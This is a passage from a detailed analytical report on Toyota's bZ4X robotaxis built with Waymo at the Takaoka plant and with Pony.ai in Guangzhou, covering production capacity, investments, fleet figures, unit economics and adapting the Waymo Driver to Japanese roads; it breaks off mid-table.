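Waymo says the plant will be able to produce tens of thousands of vehicles a year at full capacity, partly by introducing an automated assembly line over time. Its actual output seems much lower. Waymo had just over 1,500 vehicles in May 2025 and about 2,500 in February 2026, according to New Mobility News' *Waymo scales up its driverless cars with cheaper hardware* (2026). Rivers counted 4,488 in November. The fleet therefore grew by roughly 110 vehicles a month in the first nine months and 220 a month in the next nine. Producing even 20,000 vehicles a year, the minimum for "tens of thousands", would require almost 1,700 a month.

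Fleet growth only roughly measures output because it excludes finished cars not yet in service and replacements for retired cars. Waymo may also have chosen to expand slowly. But a shortage of base vehicles did not slow the fleet's growth this summer, when nearly 1,000 Ojais were waiting at the plant. Toyota could likewise assemble bZ4Xs much faster than Waymo can use them.

### Is Takaoka the first of its kind?

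According to the Brazilian site TecStudio's *Waymo escolhe Toyota bZ4X como próximo robotáxi e muda forma de fabricar* (2026), the bZ4X is the first vehicle to receive Waymo's sensors and computers on a carmaker's own assembly line. Pappas is more careful, writing that Waymo's existing vehicles "typically" get this equipment after leaving the factory. Neither Toyota nor Waymo describes the bZ4X as the first.

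The Hyundai Ioniq 5 could be a counterexample to TecStudio's claim. In announcing the partnership, Waymo (2024) said that Hyundai would assemble the cars in Georgia and that they would "then" receive the self-driving technology. InsideEVs and Briefly's *Waymo's Hyundai Ioniq 5 Robotaxis Hit The Road For Testing* describe the same order, but neither specifies where the hardware is installed. It could be in Mesa or in a separate building next to Hyundai's line.

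More recent reports do not settle this. Popa (2026) wrote in *Hyundai's answer to the EV slowdown* that Hyundai will build tens of thousands of Ioniq 5 robotaxis for Waymo in Georgia. According to a Chinese report, 界面's *现代汽车与Waymo合作，将于今年第四季度交付IONIQ 5机器人出租车* (2026), Hyundai would start delivering modified cars with Waymo's system in the last quarter of 2026. Read literally, that would mean Hyundai delivers finished robotaxis before Takaoka makes any, but a short news item is weak evidence for where a particular job is done.

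Mesa is the more likely place for Waymo to equip the Hyundai Ioniq 5. In February, Waymo named the Ojai and the Ioniq 5 as vehicles for its sixth-generation system in the same passage that described increasing production at its Phoenix-area factory. If Waymo equips the Hyundais there, Takaoka will probably be the first carmaker's plant to install the Waymo Driver. The Takaoka car would not be Toyota's first factory-built robotaxi, because the Pony.ai version already has a production line in Guangzhou.

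It is also unclear whether the work will happen on the main assembly line. The English release says the whole process will take place "under one roof", and Toyota's Japanese version puts all the steps at the same plant. Both descriptions would still be accurate if workers moved half-finished or finished cars to a separate area. iMagazine's *Toyota wpuszcza Waymo na taśmę produkcyjną* (2026) says robots will build the body, install the battery and calibrate the sensors on one line, but the companies have not announced this.

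Splitting the work between the assembly line and a side area seems more practical than doing it all on the line. The line moves at a fixed pace, so each worker has only a minute or two per car. If adding the self-driving system took ten hours of work, Toyota would need 300 extra two-minute stations, and workers there would be idle whenever an ordinary bZ4X came through. Toyota could install the cables, brackets and backup brakes on the line, before the interior trim blocks access, and leave the sensors, computer and calibration to the side area.

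### One roof or two sites

According to TecStudio, the announcement said that Toyota's approach could save duplicated labour, custom brackets and extra transport. That statement is not in the official release and may come from The Verge, which TecStudio gives as its source. The reasoning is still sound, because a separate plant may have to take apart what another factory has just assembled, and it has to receive, store and inspect every car a second time.

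The savings are probably smaller than a comparison with Mesa suggests. Carmakers already prepare Waymo's newer base vehicles for the hardware, so Mesa should have less to take apart than it would with an ordinary family car. Building at Takaoka won't eliminate transport either. Waymo designs and builds core lidar components in California, and InsideEVs describes the Phoenix-area factory as a source of hardware kits. If Takaoka uses those kits, Waymo will ship sensors across the Pacific instead of cars. That is cheaper, but customs delays or a missing part could still stop the work.

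The realistic alternative to Takaoka is a smaller integration workshop in Japan, perhaps close to the first service area, since sending a bZ4X to Arizona and back for use in Tokyo would not be sensible. A workshop might well be cheaper for 100 cars, because Takaoka would need its own calibration bays and trained staff even for such a small order, but building at Takaoka looks much better for 10,000.

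Building the car at one site should also improve quality control. If the holes for a roof bracket are two millimetres out of place, the person fitting the bracket at Takaoka can tell the people who made them the same day. With two distant sites, the carmaker might ship hundreds more bodies before anyone notices. But sharing a building can make it unclear which company is responsible for a fault in the braking connection, and each has some reason to blame the other. Toyota and Waymo have not said who will approve a finished car.

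Whether one site or two is faster depends on what is in short supply. Building everything in one place avoids weeks of shipping, but using two sites lets Waymo stockpile cars before equipping them. Jaguar delivered its last I-Paces in early 2025, and Waymo still had more than 2,000 to equip over that year and the next, so it could keep expanding its fleet long after Jaguar had stopped making the car. At Takaoka, a shortage of lidars would leave unfinished robotaxis taking up space in a busy plant, unless Toyota built ordinary bZ4Xs for private buyers until the parts arrived.

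Waymo gives up some secrecy by bringing its equipment into a carmaker's factory, particularly when that carmaker is also working with Pony.ai and reportedly developing its own self-driving system. The hardware may be less sensitive than it seems, since Waymo has already published its list of computer suppliers, according to the headline of The Next Web's *Waymo built its own robotaxi chip and published its supplier list*. Waymo could also deliver sealed units and have its own staff load the software. Calibration would be harder to hide, because Toyota's engineers could learn quite a lot from the layout of the bay and the pass marks for each test.

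Mesa has the clearest advantage when the hardware changes. Waymo designed the plant to work on several vehicle models, so it can introduce a seventh generation of hardware there once and use it on all of them. If the hardware were installed at carmakers' plants, Waymo would have to negotiate the change with each carmaker, whose engineers would rather keep a working process unchanged. This matters more for a design that Takaoka might still be building in 2031 than for a small fleet of test cars in 2027.

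### How fast Takaoka could build them

Toyota opened Takaoka in 1966 to make the Corolla, the small family car that became its best-known model. The plant has also made sport-utility vehicles since then, including the RAV4 and the Harrier.

The October release contains no production figures for the plant or for the electric line that makes the bZ4X, so the following example uses assumptions instead of Toyota's data:

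- The electric line runs for 15 hours a day in two shifts, 240 days a year.
- A slow line finishes a car every two minutes, or 108,000 a year. A fast line finishes one every minute, or 216,000 a year.
- During the period, the line makes nothing but robotaxis. Toyota would not really do this, but it shows the size of the job.
- The plant has two calibration bays, and each car spends two hours in one. Together they can handle 15 cars a day.

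| Robotaxis | Assembly on the slow line | Assembly on the fast line | Calibration in two bays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3 hours | 1.7 hours | 7 working days |
| 1,000 | 2.2 working days | 1.1 working days | 67 working days |
| 10,000 | 22 working days | 11 working days | 667 working days, or nearly three years |

Even the slow line could assemble as many cars in about ten working days as Waymo had in its driverless fleet in November. In this example, calibration limits output. Toyota would need 60 bays to keep up with the slow line, and it would have no reason to build them for a service that has not opened. At 15 robotaxis a day, only one car in 30 on the slow line would be for Waymo.

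The two-hour figure is a guess, and more bays or a faster procedure would raise the rate above 15 cars a day. But 15 a day is not too low for Waymo. Its fleet grew by about 220 cars a month this year, or ten to eleven per working day, in a country where it already has customers.

The supply of parts may be a firmer limit than Takaoka's working hours, because running the plant longer would not solve a parts shortage. Ten thousand robotaxis with sixth-generation hardware would need 130,000 cameras, 40,000 lidars and 60,000 radars, plus 20,000 of Waymo's custom chips if each car has two. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, makes those chips, and Waymo also relies on AMD, Nvidia and others for hardware, according to CBT News' *Waymo details custom chip built to speed up robotaxi reaction time*.

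Toyota would also compete with Waymo's other vehicles for the same parts. Hyundai reportedly plans to supply 50,000 Ioniq 5s by 2028 (S&P Global, *Hyundai to supply Waymo with 50,000 Ioniq 5 autonomous vehicles by 2028*), and those cars alone would need 200,000 lidars. Waymo would have to decide how many kits to send to Japan and how many to keep for American cities where cars fitted with them could earn fares immediately.

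The size of the electric line is therefore a poor guide to how many robotaxis Toyota will build. Photographs of calibration bays at Takaoka, or news that a supplier is making Waymo's sensors in Japan, would be better evidence that Toyota is preparing for thousands of cars, since it could build the first hundred with a few technicians in a corner of the plant.

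## Toyota's two bZ4X robotaxi programmes: Waymo and Pony.ai

Toyota was already making a bZ4X robotaxi with Pony.ai when it announced the one with Waymo. Pony.ai is a Chinese self-driving company, founded in 2016, that runs driverless taxis in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen. One of Toyota's Chinese joint ventures builds the Pony.ai car in Guangzhou, where the public could hail it from 16 November 2026, 17 days after the Waymo announcement. Conditions for launching a robotaxi are different in Japan, but the Guangzhou car is still the best available guide to how long the Takaoka car might take to reach passengers.

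### Toyota's investment and the joint venture

Toyota and Pony.ai have worked together since 2019, and by August 2023 Toyota had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in the company, according to Reuters (2023). More exact figures come from weaker sources. The car site AutoUA puts Toyota's 2020 investment at about €341 million. Hypebeast's *Toyota Wants to Mass Produce AI-Powered "Fully Driverless Robotaxis"* puts the total by 2023 at roughly $539 million, but this includes $139 million for a new joint venture, part of which probably came from Pony.ai. Without the joint venture money, the total is $400 million, which matches AutoUA's figure at an exchange rate of $1.17 to the euro.

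Toyota may no longer hold the Pony.ai shares it bought. Quiver Quantitative, a site that tracks American securities filings, shows that 42.5 million Pony.ai shares, worth an estimated $616 million, dropped out of Toyota's reported portfolio in the last quarter of 2025. That was nearly 10% of the company, which had 433.5 million shares at the end of the year, according to the annual filing attached to Pony.ai's *Overseas Regulatory Announcement* (2026). The obvious explanation is that Toyota sold the shares, but it could also have kept them and moved them to Hong Kong, where Pony.ai listed in late 2025. American portfolio filings would not show shares held there, because they cover only securities traded in the United States.

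The joint venture is a separate company, Zhuifeng Intelligent Technology, formed by Pony.ai, GAC Toyota and Toyota's Chinese investment company. The partners announced it in August 2023 with an investment of 1 billion yuan and set it up the following spring. MarkLines' *JV among GAC Toyota, Toyota China, and Pony.ai established* gives its registered capital as 798 million yuan, while China Daily's *Pony.ai's JV with Toyota to spur robotaxi development* (2024) gives more than 1 billion. The larger figure is probably the total planned investment, some of which a Chinese joint venture can borrow.

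Toyota and the state-owned Guangzhou carmaker GAC each own half of GAC Toyota, which builds the cars, according to Electrek. Toyota therefore has both a direct stake in Zhuifeng and an indirect one through GAC Toyota. News coverage of the November launch does not give the three partners' shares. If each held a third, Toyota's economic interest would be half, with a third held directly and a sixth through GAC Toyota. GAC is in a slightly awkward position because it also makes a competing robotaxi with Pony.ai, based on its own Aion V.

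### From the production line to the first passengers

Pony.ai's earlier Toyota robotaxis were converted from existing models, mainly the Lexus RX 450h and the Sienna minivan. It had about 200 Toyota and Lexus robotaxis by August 2023, according to *Toyota Forms Joint Venture With Pony.ai To Mass Produce Robotaxis In China* (Dnistran, 2023). Pony.ai and Toyota worked together on the bZ4X robotaxi from the start. Pony.ai set requirements for the vehicle based on its operating experience, and Toyota designed the redundancy and the cabin controls, according to *Pony.ai Launches 7th-Gen bZ4X Robotaxi Pilot Operations in Guangzhou* (Gasgoo, 2026).

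Gasgoo contrasts this with retrofitting. The contrast is fair for the robotaxi version but not for the bZ4X itself, which Toyota designed as a family car. AutoUA says the robotaxi looks almost identical to the ordinary model.

Toyota's work on redundancy also matters for Takaoka, because Toyota and Waymo have not described any redundant systems in their car. The Guangzhou car has redundant control systems on a Toyota platform intended for Level 4, so Toyota has solved the problem of redundancy for a bZ4X at least once. It would have little reason to start again for Waymo, although the Japanese car may use different suppliers and Waymo may have stricter requirements.

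In April 2025 Pony.ai showed three models with its new system, made with Toyota, GAC and the Beijing carmaker BAIC, and scheduled production to start that year. But the first series-built bZ4X did not leave the line at GAC Toyota's fifth plant until February 2026, according to Pony.ai's *Pony.ai and Toyota Advance Robotaxi Commercialization with Mass-Produced bZ4X Robotaxis* (2026). By late April the car had a permit for road tests in Guangzhou. Public rides began in November in Nansha, a district in the south of the city where Pony.ai has its headquarters, according to 界面's *丰田Robotaxi业务进入示范运营阶段* (2026).

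Pony.ai and Toyota took about nine months to get from the first production car to the first public passengers. They did this in a city where Pony.ai already had a driverless service, permits and maps, using a self-driving system that already carried passengers in other models. On the same schedule, a car that left Takaoka in January 2027 would take its first riders that October. Waymo has no driverless service in Japan yet, so it will probably need longer. This is another reason to treat 2027 as a year of tests for the Toyota.

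Descriptions of the Guangzhou service differ. Gasgoo calls it "pilot operations", and 陈 (2026) warns in *小马智行与丰田量产Robotaxi广州接单 L4自动驾驶加速运营落地* that putting a production car into a pilot service is not the same as running a large business. Two days after the launch, Pony.ai (2026) told investors in *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* that all three of its new models, including the Toyota, were in fully driverless commercial operation. Both descriptions could be accurate, because Pony.ai also runs its commercial service in central Guangzhou under what the city calls a demonstration licence. Gasgoo also says the partnership now covers four cities, but that figure probably includes the older Lexus and Sienna cars, since the bZ4X started in Nansha.

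### How many bZ4X robotaxis there are

The companies planned to build more than 1,000 bZ4X robotaxis in 2026. In April they expected to put 1,000 on the road in China's largest cities that year, according to Pony.ai's *Pony.ai Drives Commercialization at Scale with Lower-Cost Robotaxis* (2026). Pony.ai also aimed to have more than 3,000 robotaxis of all kinds by the end of the year, Ren reported in *Pony AI and Toyota roll out mass-produced robotaxis*. It has since raised that target to 3,500.

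| Date | Pony.ai's whole fleet |
|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 270 |
| 25 March 2026 | 1,446 |
| 30 June 2026 | 1,975 |
| 30 September 2026 | 2,768 |
| Target for the end of 2026 | 3,500 |

The June figure comes from AutoTechInsight's 2026 report on Pony.ai's second quarter, and the others come from Pony.ai. Pony.ai added 793 cars in the third quarter and needs 732 more in the fourth to meet its overall target, which looks achievable.

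The target for the bZ4X is much harder to check, because Pony.ai did not count the Toyota separately in its third-quarter results. Pony.ai could reach 3,500 mostly with GAC and BAIC cars. A footnote in its *Annual Report 2025* also shows that the March fleet figure was the number of vehicles produced, whether or not they were in service. If Pony.ai still counts this way, the September total may include several hundred bZ4Xs that had never carried a member of the public.

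A launch in one district of one city suggests that tens or perhaps a few hundred bZ4Xs were taking passengers by late November, well short of 1,000, but this is a guess. A breakdown by model in Pony.ai's full-year results would show the actual number.

### Pony.ai's hardware and what a car earns

The bZ4X carries Pony.ai's seventh-generation system, which the company introduced at the Shanghai motor show in April 2025. Like Waymo, Pony.ai uses both cameras and lidar. Pony.ai claimed that the system was the world's first Level 4 system built on vehicle-grade chips, according to China Daily's *Pony.ai debuts new robotaxi system at Auto Shanghai* (2025). These chips meet the car industry's standards for heat, vibration and long service, which ordinary computer parts often don't.

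Pony.ai gives the system a design life of ten years or 600,000 km, which averages 164 km a day over ten years. A busy taxi covering 300 km a day would reach 600,000 km in about five and a half years, so the system is likely to reach its distance limit before its age limit.

Pony.ai's software, which it calls its Virtual Driver, is meant to work in any vehicle. Pony.ai trains it partly in a simulator called PonyWorld, which generates traffic scenes with matching sensor data and scores the software's driving. Pony.ai can run the software through rare situations many times, so it can improve by trial and error and isn't limited to copying human drivers. This also helps explain how Pony.ai could launch three robotaxi models within about a year.

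The company's best-known cost figure is a 70% reduction in the cost of the self-driving hardware from the previous generation, not in the cost of the whole car. If that hardware had made up half the cost of an earlier robotaxi, the saving would have cut the total by 35%. The percentage is also hard to compare with Waymo's costs without the starting price.

Pony.ai also saves on insurance. It reports that the premium for each seventh-generation car fell by 19% at renewal, to about 40% of the premium for a taxi with a driver, compared with about 50% in 2025. The figure is Pony.ai's own, but insurers have a financial reason not to underestimate the risk.

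Pony.ai's most specific earnings figure is from 22 March 2026, when its seventh-generation cars in Shenzhen averaged a record 394 yuan ($56) each in net revenue from 25 orders, or just under 16 yuan ($2.25) per order. A car earning that much every day would bring in about 144,000 yuan ($20,600) a year. None of this revenue came from Toyotas, because the bZ4X had not yet opened to the public.

Pony.ai also reports that its robotaxis reached "unit economics breakeven" across Guangzhou in November 2025 and across Shenzhen in February 2026, meaning roughly that a car's revenue covered the costs of owning and running it. 虎嗅网's *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026), a critical analysis on a Chinese business site, points out that the measure excludes the costs of research at headquarters, launching in new cities and expanding abroad. In the third quarter of 2026, Pony.ai spent $60.1 million on research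 and development, more than its revenue of $44.6 million, and made an operating loss of $68.7 million.

Passenger fares probably account for only part of the growth. Pony.ai's robotaxi revenue in that quarter was 119.1 million yuan, 165% more than a year earlier, and its fleet averaged roughly 2,370 cars. If every car had earned the March record of 394 yuan on each of the 92 days, fares would have totalled about 86 million yuan. Unless the cars earned more than that record in summer, at least a quarter of the revenue must have come from something else.

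Most of the rest is probably vehicle sales. Under what Pony.ai calls joint deployment, a partner buys the robotaxis and Pony.ai collects licence fees for as long as they run, according to 杨 (2026) in *小马智行2026年三季度营收2.99亿，同比增长75.2%*. In March, for example, Pony.ai delivered more than 100 Aion Vs to the ride-hailing company behind OnTime Mobility, according to *Pony.ai and Chenqi Mobility Launch Joint Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). Pony.ai earns the sale price of each car only once, so further sales depend on partners finding the cars profitable enough to order more. It has time to see whether they do, because it had $1.15 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of September and an outflow of $78 million in the quarter.

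### The two programmes compared

| | With Waymo | With Pony.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Market | Japan first, then the United Kingdom and other Waymo markets. News On Japan reports that the first area is undecided | China's largest cities, starting with Guangzhou |
| Plant | Takaoka, owned by Toyota | GAC Toyota's fifth plant, Guangzhou |
| Self-driving supplier | Waymo | Pony.ai |
| Operator | Waymo's ride-hailing service, according to Toyota | Pony.ai, with upkeep through Toyota dealers |
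| Owner of the cars | Not announced | Probably the joint venture, at least for the first 1,000 |
| Stage in early December 2026 | Car shown; tests due in 2027 | Open to the public since 16 November |
| Volume | Not announced | More than 1,000 planned for 2026; number built not published |
| Disclosed money | None | 1 billion yuan for the joint venture, plus Toyota's earlier investment in Pony.ai |

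The ownership entry for Pony.ai is inferred from a MarkLines report that the joint venture itself plans to introduce the first 1,000 cars. Pony.ai counts the same 1,000 cars under joint deployment, in which partners pay for the vehicles.

Toyota has taken on more risk in China. It helped pay for the joint venture and will share the loss if the cars don't earn enough. With Waymo it may only be selling vehicles, which would give it a smaller but safer return, though the companies have not disclosed the terms.

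### Why Toyota might want both

Toyota could hardly use the same supplier in China and the United States. The US rule on connected vehicles bars Pony.ai's software. China allows only licensed companies to survey its roads in detail and restricts the export of data that cars collect. Because a robotaxi records its surroundings as it drives, Waymo would need a Chinese mapping partner and probably a separate computer system in China.

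Foreign ownership is less of an obstacle. Pony.ai told American regulators in its annual filing that China encourages foreign investment in autonomous driving, and Pony.ai's own parent company is in the Cayman Islands. Waymo would have more difficulty with handling maps and data, and with the political risk of building a business that either the American or the Chinese government could shut down.

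Toyota also had commercial reasons to choose a Chinese partner. When it formed the joint venture in 2023, the head of its China division, Tatsuro Ueda, said the Chinese market was developing at unprecedented speed and presented the venture as part of adapting Toyota to China, according to Laoyaoba. Pony.ai already had a ride-hailing app, permits and local parts suppliers. Toyota signed its preliminary agreement with Waymo about 20 months after forming the joint venture, so it may have chosen a partner for China and then, separately, one for other countries, rather than planning two programmes from the start.

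Having two partners is only a partial hedge for Toyota. If Waymo struggled in Tokyo, Toyota could not easily send Guangzhou cars to replace the Takaoka ones, because Pony.ai would need its own maps, tests and permits for Japan. Toyota can, however, share knowledge between the programmes. Its Chinese dealers are learning to maintain, charge and clean robotaxis, and its engineers will find out which doors, seats and backup parts wear out first. Some of this would be useful in Japan whichever company supplied the software.

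Toyota also has smaller self-driving projects. It has invested in May Mobility, an American company that installs its self-driving system in Toyota's Sienna minivan, which Pony.ai also used. Toyota's own e-Palette, a box-shaped electric shuttle, carried athletes around the Olympic and Paralympic village in Tokyo in 2021. Toyota briefly suspended the shuttles there after one hit a visually impaired judo competitor. The e-Palette suits groups travelling on short, fixed routes, so it hardly competes with the bZ4X. May Mobility's Sienna comes closer to competing because it can also serve as a taxi.

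This approach requires extra engineering because Toyota has to support two sets of sensors, two computers and two connections to the steering and brakes. A change to the bZ4X's bodywork could also force both partners to recalibrate. Toyota can limit the duplication by using the same backup systems in both cars, but it has not said whether it does. With a few hundred cars in each country, the extra work might cost Toyota more than it earns from them.

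The two programmes may also compete in the United Kingdom. Pony.ai is already testing in Manchester and preparing to launch there and in London, while Toyota and Waymo plan to bring their bZ4X to the country. Pony.ai has announced an overseas version of its seventh-generation robotaxi, and if it chose the bZ4X for Britain, Toyotas with rival driving systems could compete for the same passengers. Toyota would sell cars whichever service passengers chose, but Waymo might be unhappy that Toyota was also supplying its competitor.

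Dependence on other companies' software is probably the more serious long-term problem. Pony.ai runs the app that passengers use in Guangzhou, and Waymo will run the service for the Takaoka cars, so Toyota will have little direct contact with riders. Both partners also buy cars from Toyota's competitors, Pony.ai from GAC and BAIC, and Waymo from Hyundai and Zeekr. Toyota is reportedly developing its own self-driving system for private cars, which could eventually reduce this dependence. But if that system became good enough for a taxi, Toyota would be competing with the two companies that now buy its robotaxis.

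## Adapting the Waymo Driver to Japanese roads

Waymo began preparing its software for Tokyo almost two years before it announced the Toyota bZ4X robotaxi, using the Jaguar I-Pace. When the bZ4X tests start in 2027, the software will already have been used in Japan, but with the I-Pace's sensors, brakes and steering.

### The Tokyo tests since December 2024

In December 2024, Waymo announced its first tests outside the United States, together with Nihon Kotsu, Tokyo's largest taxi company, and the taxi app GO. Waymo's *Partnering with Nihon Kotsu and GO on our first international road trip* (2024) named seven central wards where the work would start: Minato, Shinjuku, Shibuya, Chiyoda, Chūō, Shinagawa and Kōtō. NBC Chicago reported that Waymo would also use a closed course in the United States that imitates Japanese driving conditions, and that it expected the first phase to last several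 quarters.

The test fleet had 25 I-Paces, according to Claims Journal (2025). Nihon Kotsu opened a depot for them and sent crew members to Phoenix for training. The companies showed one of the cars at an event in Tokyo on 10 April 2025, and Nihon Kotsu's drivers began driving the fleet manually that month.

| Stage | Who drives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| From April 2025 | Nihon Kotsu staff, by hand | 3D maps and recordings of how professional drivers handle Tokyo traffic |
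| Under way by March 2026 | The Waymo Driver, with Nihon Kotsu staff at the wheel as safety drivers | Recordings of the software's own decisions, and of the moments when a person took over |
| Alongside both | The Waymo Driver, in simulation | Variants of recorded scenes with different weather, light or traffic |
| Not reached by September 2026 | The Waymo Driver, with nobody at the wheel | Experience of rider-only driving in Japan |

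It is unclear when the second stage began. In January 2026, Malay Mail (2026), citing The Japan Times, reported that details of the tests were scarce. After a press briefing in Tokyo on 27 March, Waymo (2026) described autonomous driving with Nihon Kotsu crew as already under way. In September, Waymo wrote that its cars had been driving autonomously in the city "over the past year", which, taken literally, would put the start at around September 2025.

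Panigrahi also suggested at the March briefing that a Tokyo launch could be ready in a few months, according to Road to Autonomy, which took this to mean July or August. The service didn't launch in either month, and on 14 September the three companies agreed to prepare for a driverless service in 2027, provided they get the permits and finish validating the technology. News On Japan's *Japan Aims to Launch First Fully Driverless Taxis in 2027* reported the next day that the test cars still had Nihon Kotsu drivers on board.

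The maps, the most straightforward product of this work, record things that seldom change, such as kerbs, lanes and the positions of traffic lights. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says the company treats a map as one more input, like a sensor, and that the map is especially helpful in poor visibility. With a map, the computer can focus on whatever is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. Waymo also uses the maps to build a digital version of downtown Tokyo, where engineers can test the software without a car (Waymo, 2025).

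Recordings of safety drivers taking over are probably the most useful, because they show when a professional didn't trust the software. The driver may have been wrong, but Waymo's simulator can continue a recorded drive along a different route, according to Waymo (2026), so engineers can estimate what would have happened if the driver hadn't intervened. They can also change the scene to night, add fog or alter what other road users do. A recording from one evening in Shibuya could yield hundreds of test cases, although they would all share any mistakes in the original.

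Waymo needs simulation because 25 cars can log relatively few kilometres. If each drove 150 km a day for 300 days a year, the fleet would cover about 1.1 million km annually, compared with the more than 300 million km Waymo had driven autonomously in the United States by March 2026. The software must therefore learn most of what it needs for driving in Tokyo from American roads or simulation.

Waymo says that neither simulation nor supervised driving can replace experience with no human in the car, because a person at the wheel may compensate for problems without noticing them. By that standard, the Tokyo tests had not yet produced the most valuable evidence by September.

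### The Waymo Foundation Model

Waymo adapts a large AI model, the Waymo Foundation Model, to drive the car, simulate traffic and judge the driving. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls these versions the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic.

When the model drives, two parts of it process the surroundings at different speeds. The fast part, the sensor fusion encoder, combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and identifies the objects around the car. The slow part is a vision-language model, which connects images with general knowledge of the kind found in text. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini and uses it for rare or complicated scenes. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire and the lane past it may be clear, but the slow part can signal that the car should turn around or take another route.

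A third part, the world decoder, uses both results to predict what other road users will do and to propose a path for the car. Waymo's slides for the machine-learning conference MLSys also list the car's own history as an input. Before the car acts, a separate validation layer checks the proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. In Japan, that layer will need to use Japanese traffic laws, which is one of the easier changes to make because the laws are already written down.

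The full model is too big to run in a car. Waymo uses it as a "teacher" to train smaller "student" models to reproduce its behaviour with much less computing power.

In February 2026, Waymo announced a simulation model called the Waymo World Model. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that generates interactive 3D scenes and was trained on a very large collection of videos. Engineers can change how the Waymo car drives, rearrange the road and the traffic, or set the weather and time of day with a written description. The other road users respond to what the car does, whereas in a simple replay, a recorded cyclist would ride straight on even if the simulated car had moved into the cyclist's path.

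The videos Genie was trained on presumably include many Japanese streets, so the simulator may produce a convincing Tokyo alley that no Waymo car has visited. It is harder to know whether the simulated people in that alley behave like real people in Tokyo.

The Critic examines real and simulated drives and flags poor driving, from breaking traffic laws to uncomfortable braking. Waymo then generates better behaviour for those moments and trains the Driver on it. The new version must pass tests in the Simulator, a check by the Critic and a safety review before Waymo puts it on the road. The Driver also learns by trial and error in simulation, receiving rewards and penalties for its actions.

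Waymo presents the shared model as a strength because improving it can help the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic. But an error in the model could also affect all three. If it represents a Japanese driving custom incorrectly, the Driver may handle the custom badly, the Simulator may leave it out of the traffic it generates, and the Critic may not flag the mistake. The Critic is therefore only partly independent of the Driver, although Waymo says a good Critic keeps the Driver from "grading its own homework". Waymo also relies on expert human judgement, and in Tokyo the Nihon Kotsu drivers are a particularly good check because they learned to drive there without the model.

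### What Japanese roads demand

In its accounts of Tokyo, Waymo mentions left-hand traffic, narrow neighbourhood roads and dense crowds. Japanese traffic law and custom add several smaller differences, some of which may be harder to adapt to.

Because Japan drives on the left, right turns cross oncoming traffic and left turns are tighter, with cyclists coming up on the inside. Engineers could mirror American recordings to get rough examples of driving on the left, but the lettering on signs would be backwards and the recorded traffic would still reflect American driving habits.

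Signals and signs are easier because they follow published rules. A Japanese stop sign is a red triangle that points down. A green arrow can appear with a red light and permits movement only in that direction. American drivers can usually turn right at a red light after stopping, but Japan has no general rule that allows left turns on red. Drivers in Japan also normally have to stop before a railway crossing even when the barrier is up, so the software must stop the car when nothing seems to be in the way.

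Many backstreets have no pavement, only a painted line at the edge, and utility poles often stand inside the line. A pedestrian who walks around a pole steps into the path of the car. The software has to slow the car and predict each person's next few steps, because a car that treated everyone near the road as about to cross would hardly move. Human drivers and cameras can both use the convex mirrors at blind corners, but a laser pulse that bounces off a mirror can make an object seem to be behind the mirror. The government scheduled a cut in the default speed limit on streets without a centre line, from 60 to 30 km/h, for September 2026. A cautious robotaxi should then hold up other drivers less.

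Cyclists in Japan should generally use the road, but children, older people and some others may ride on the pavement. The Waymo Driver therefore has to account for bicycles coming off the pavement at crossings as well as those at the left edge of the road. It also has to handle bicycles going the wrong way, which is illegal but not unusual.

The passenger's exact location is often a bad place for a taxi to stop. Japanese law forbids stopping within five metres of a junction or pedestrian crossing, and within ten metres of a bus stop during service hours. The Ginza district also restricts taxi pick-ups to marked ranks late on weekday evenings. On a narrow street, the car may block everyone behind it while a passenger loads a suitcase, so the software has to balance the passenger's walk against the delay to others. The kerb is on the left, so the left rear door is the important one to automate.

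Courtesy between drivers is probably the hardest part of Japanese driving to write down as rules. Flashing the headlights often means "go ahead", but it can also be a warning. Two or three blinks of the hazard lights often mean "thank you", but a parked van uses the same lights to show that it has stopped. The software can treat these signals as evidence of what the other driver will do, but it should still wait until the other car does it. It also has to avoid yielding so often that the car never gets through.

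Heavy rain affects both the sensors and the tyres. A car's braking distance is about *v*²/(2*μg*), where *v* is its speed, *μ* the grip of the road and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. At 40 km/h, this is about 9 metres on a dry road with a grip of 0.7 and about 16 metres on a wet one with a grip of 0.4. Radar is most useful in this weather, but Waymo's description of the World Model mentions only simulated camera and lidar data. If the simulator cannot produce realistic radar data, Waymo will have to rely more on real storms, and Tokyo's rainy and typhoon seasons each come only once a year.

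### One scene, from sensors to decision

A made-up example shows how the parts of the system could work together. An I-Pace is driving at 20 km/h in the evening along a wet two-way street five metres wide. A delivery van is stopped on the left, 30 metres ahead, with its hazard lights on. A cyclist ten metres in front of the car is riding in the same direction at 12 km/h. An oncoming taxi flashes its headlights.

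The cameras pick up the van's blinking lights and the flash from the taxi. Lidar measures a gap of 2.9 metres between the van and the opposite wall. Radar shows that the taxi is slowing, and the map shows that the street is two-way. From this, the slow part of the model might infer that someone is making a delivery and that the taxi driver is probably letting the car go first.

The world decoder predicts that the cyclist will swing to the right around the van. It also has to allow for a delivery worker stepping out from behind the van, and for the taxi driver changing their mind. It can then compare three options:

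- Overtake the cyclist before the van. The car is only 8 km/h faster, or 2.2 metres a second, and would have to gain about 22 metres to get safely in front. That takes ten seconds, in which the car travels 55 metres. The van is too close.
- Stop before the van and let the taxi through first. This is safe, but if the taxi driver is also waiting, everyone sits there.
- Follow the cyclist through the gap. This is quickest if the taxi waits. If it doesn't, the car and the taxi will meet nose to nose with a bicycle between them.

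The car can delay choosing between the last two options by slowing to the cyclist's speed and checking whether the taxi stops. At 12 km/h on the wet road, it needs about 2.4 metres to stop, including a 0.3-second delay, so it can wait until it is about three metres from the van to decide. It enters the gap only if radar shows that the taxi has stopped and the cyclist is clear.

The validation layer checks the path one last time. The car is 1.9 metres wide, which leaves about half a metre on each side and less at the mirrors. The layer might accept that clearance at walking pace but reject it at 20 km/h. Afterwards, the Critic might flag the drive if the car hesitated too long, and engineers could rerun the scene with a taxi that flashed its lights and then kept coming.

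### From the Jaguar to the Toyota

If a bZ4X drove down the same street, the van, the cyclist and the taxi would behave much as before, but the car's sensors would measure them from different positions, and the car would respond differently to the same driving commands.

| | What Waymo can carry over | What it must do again for the bZ4X |
|---|---|---|
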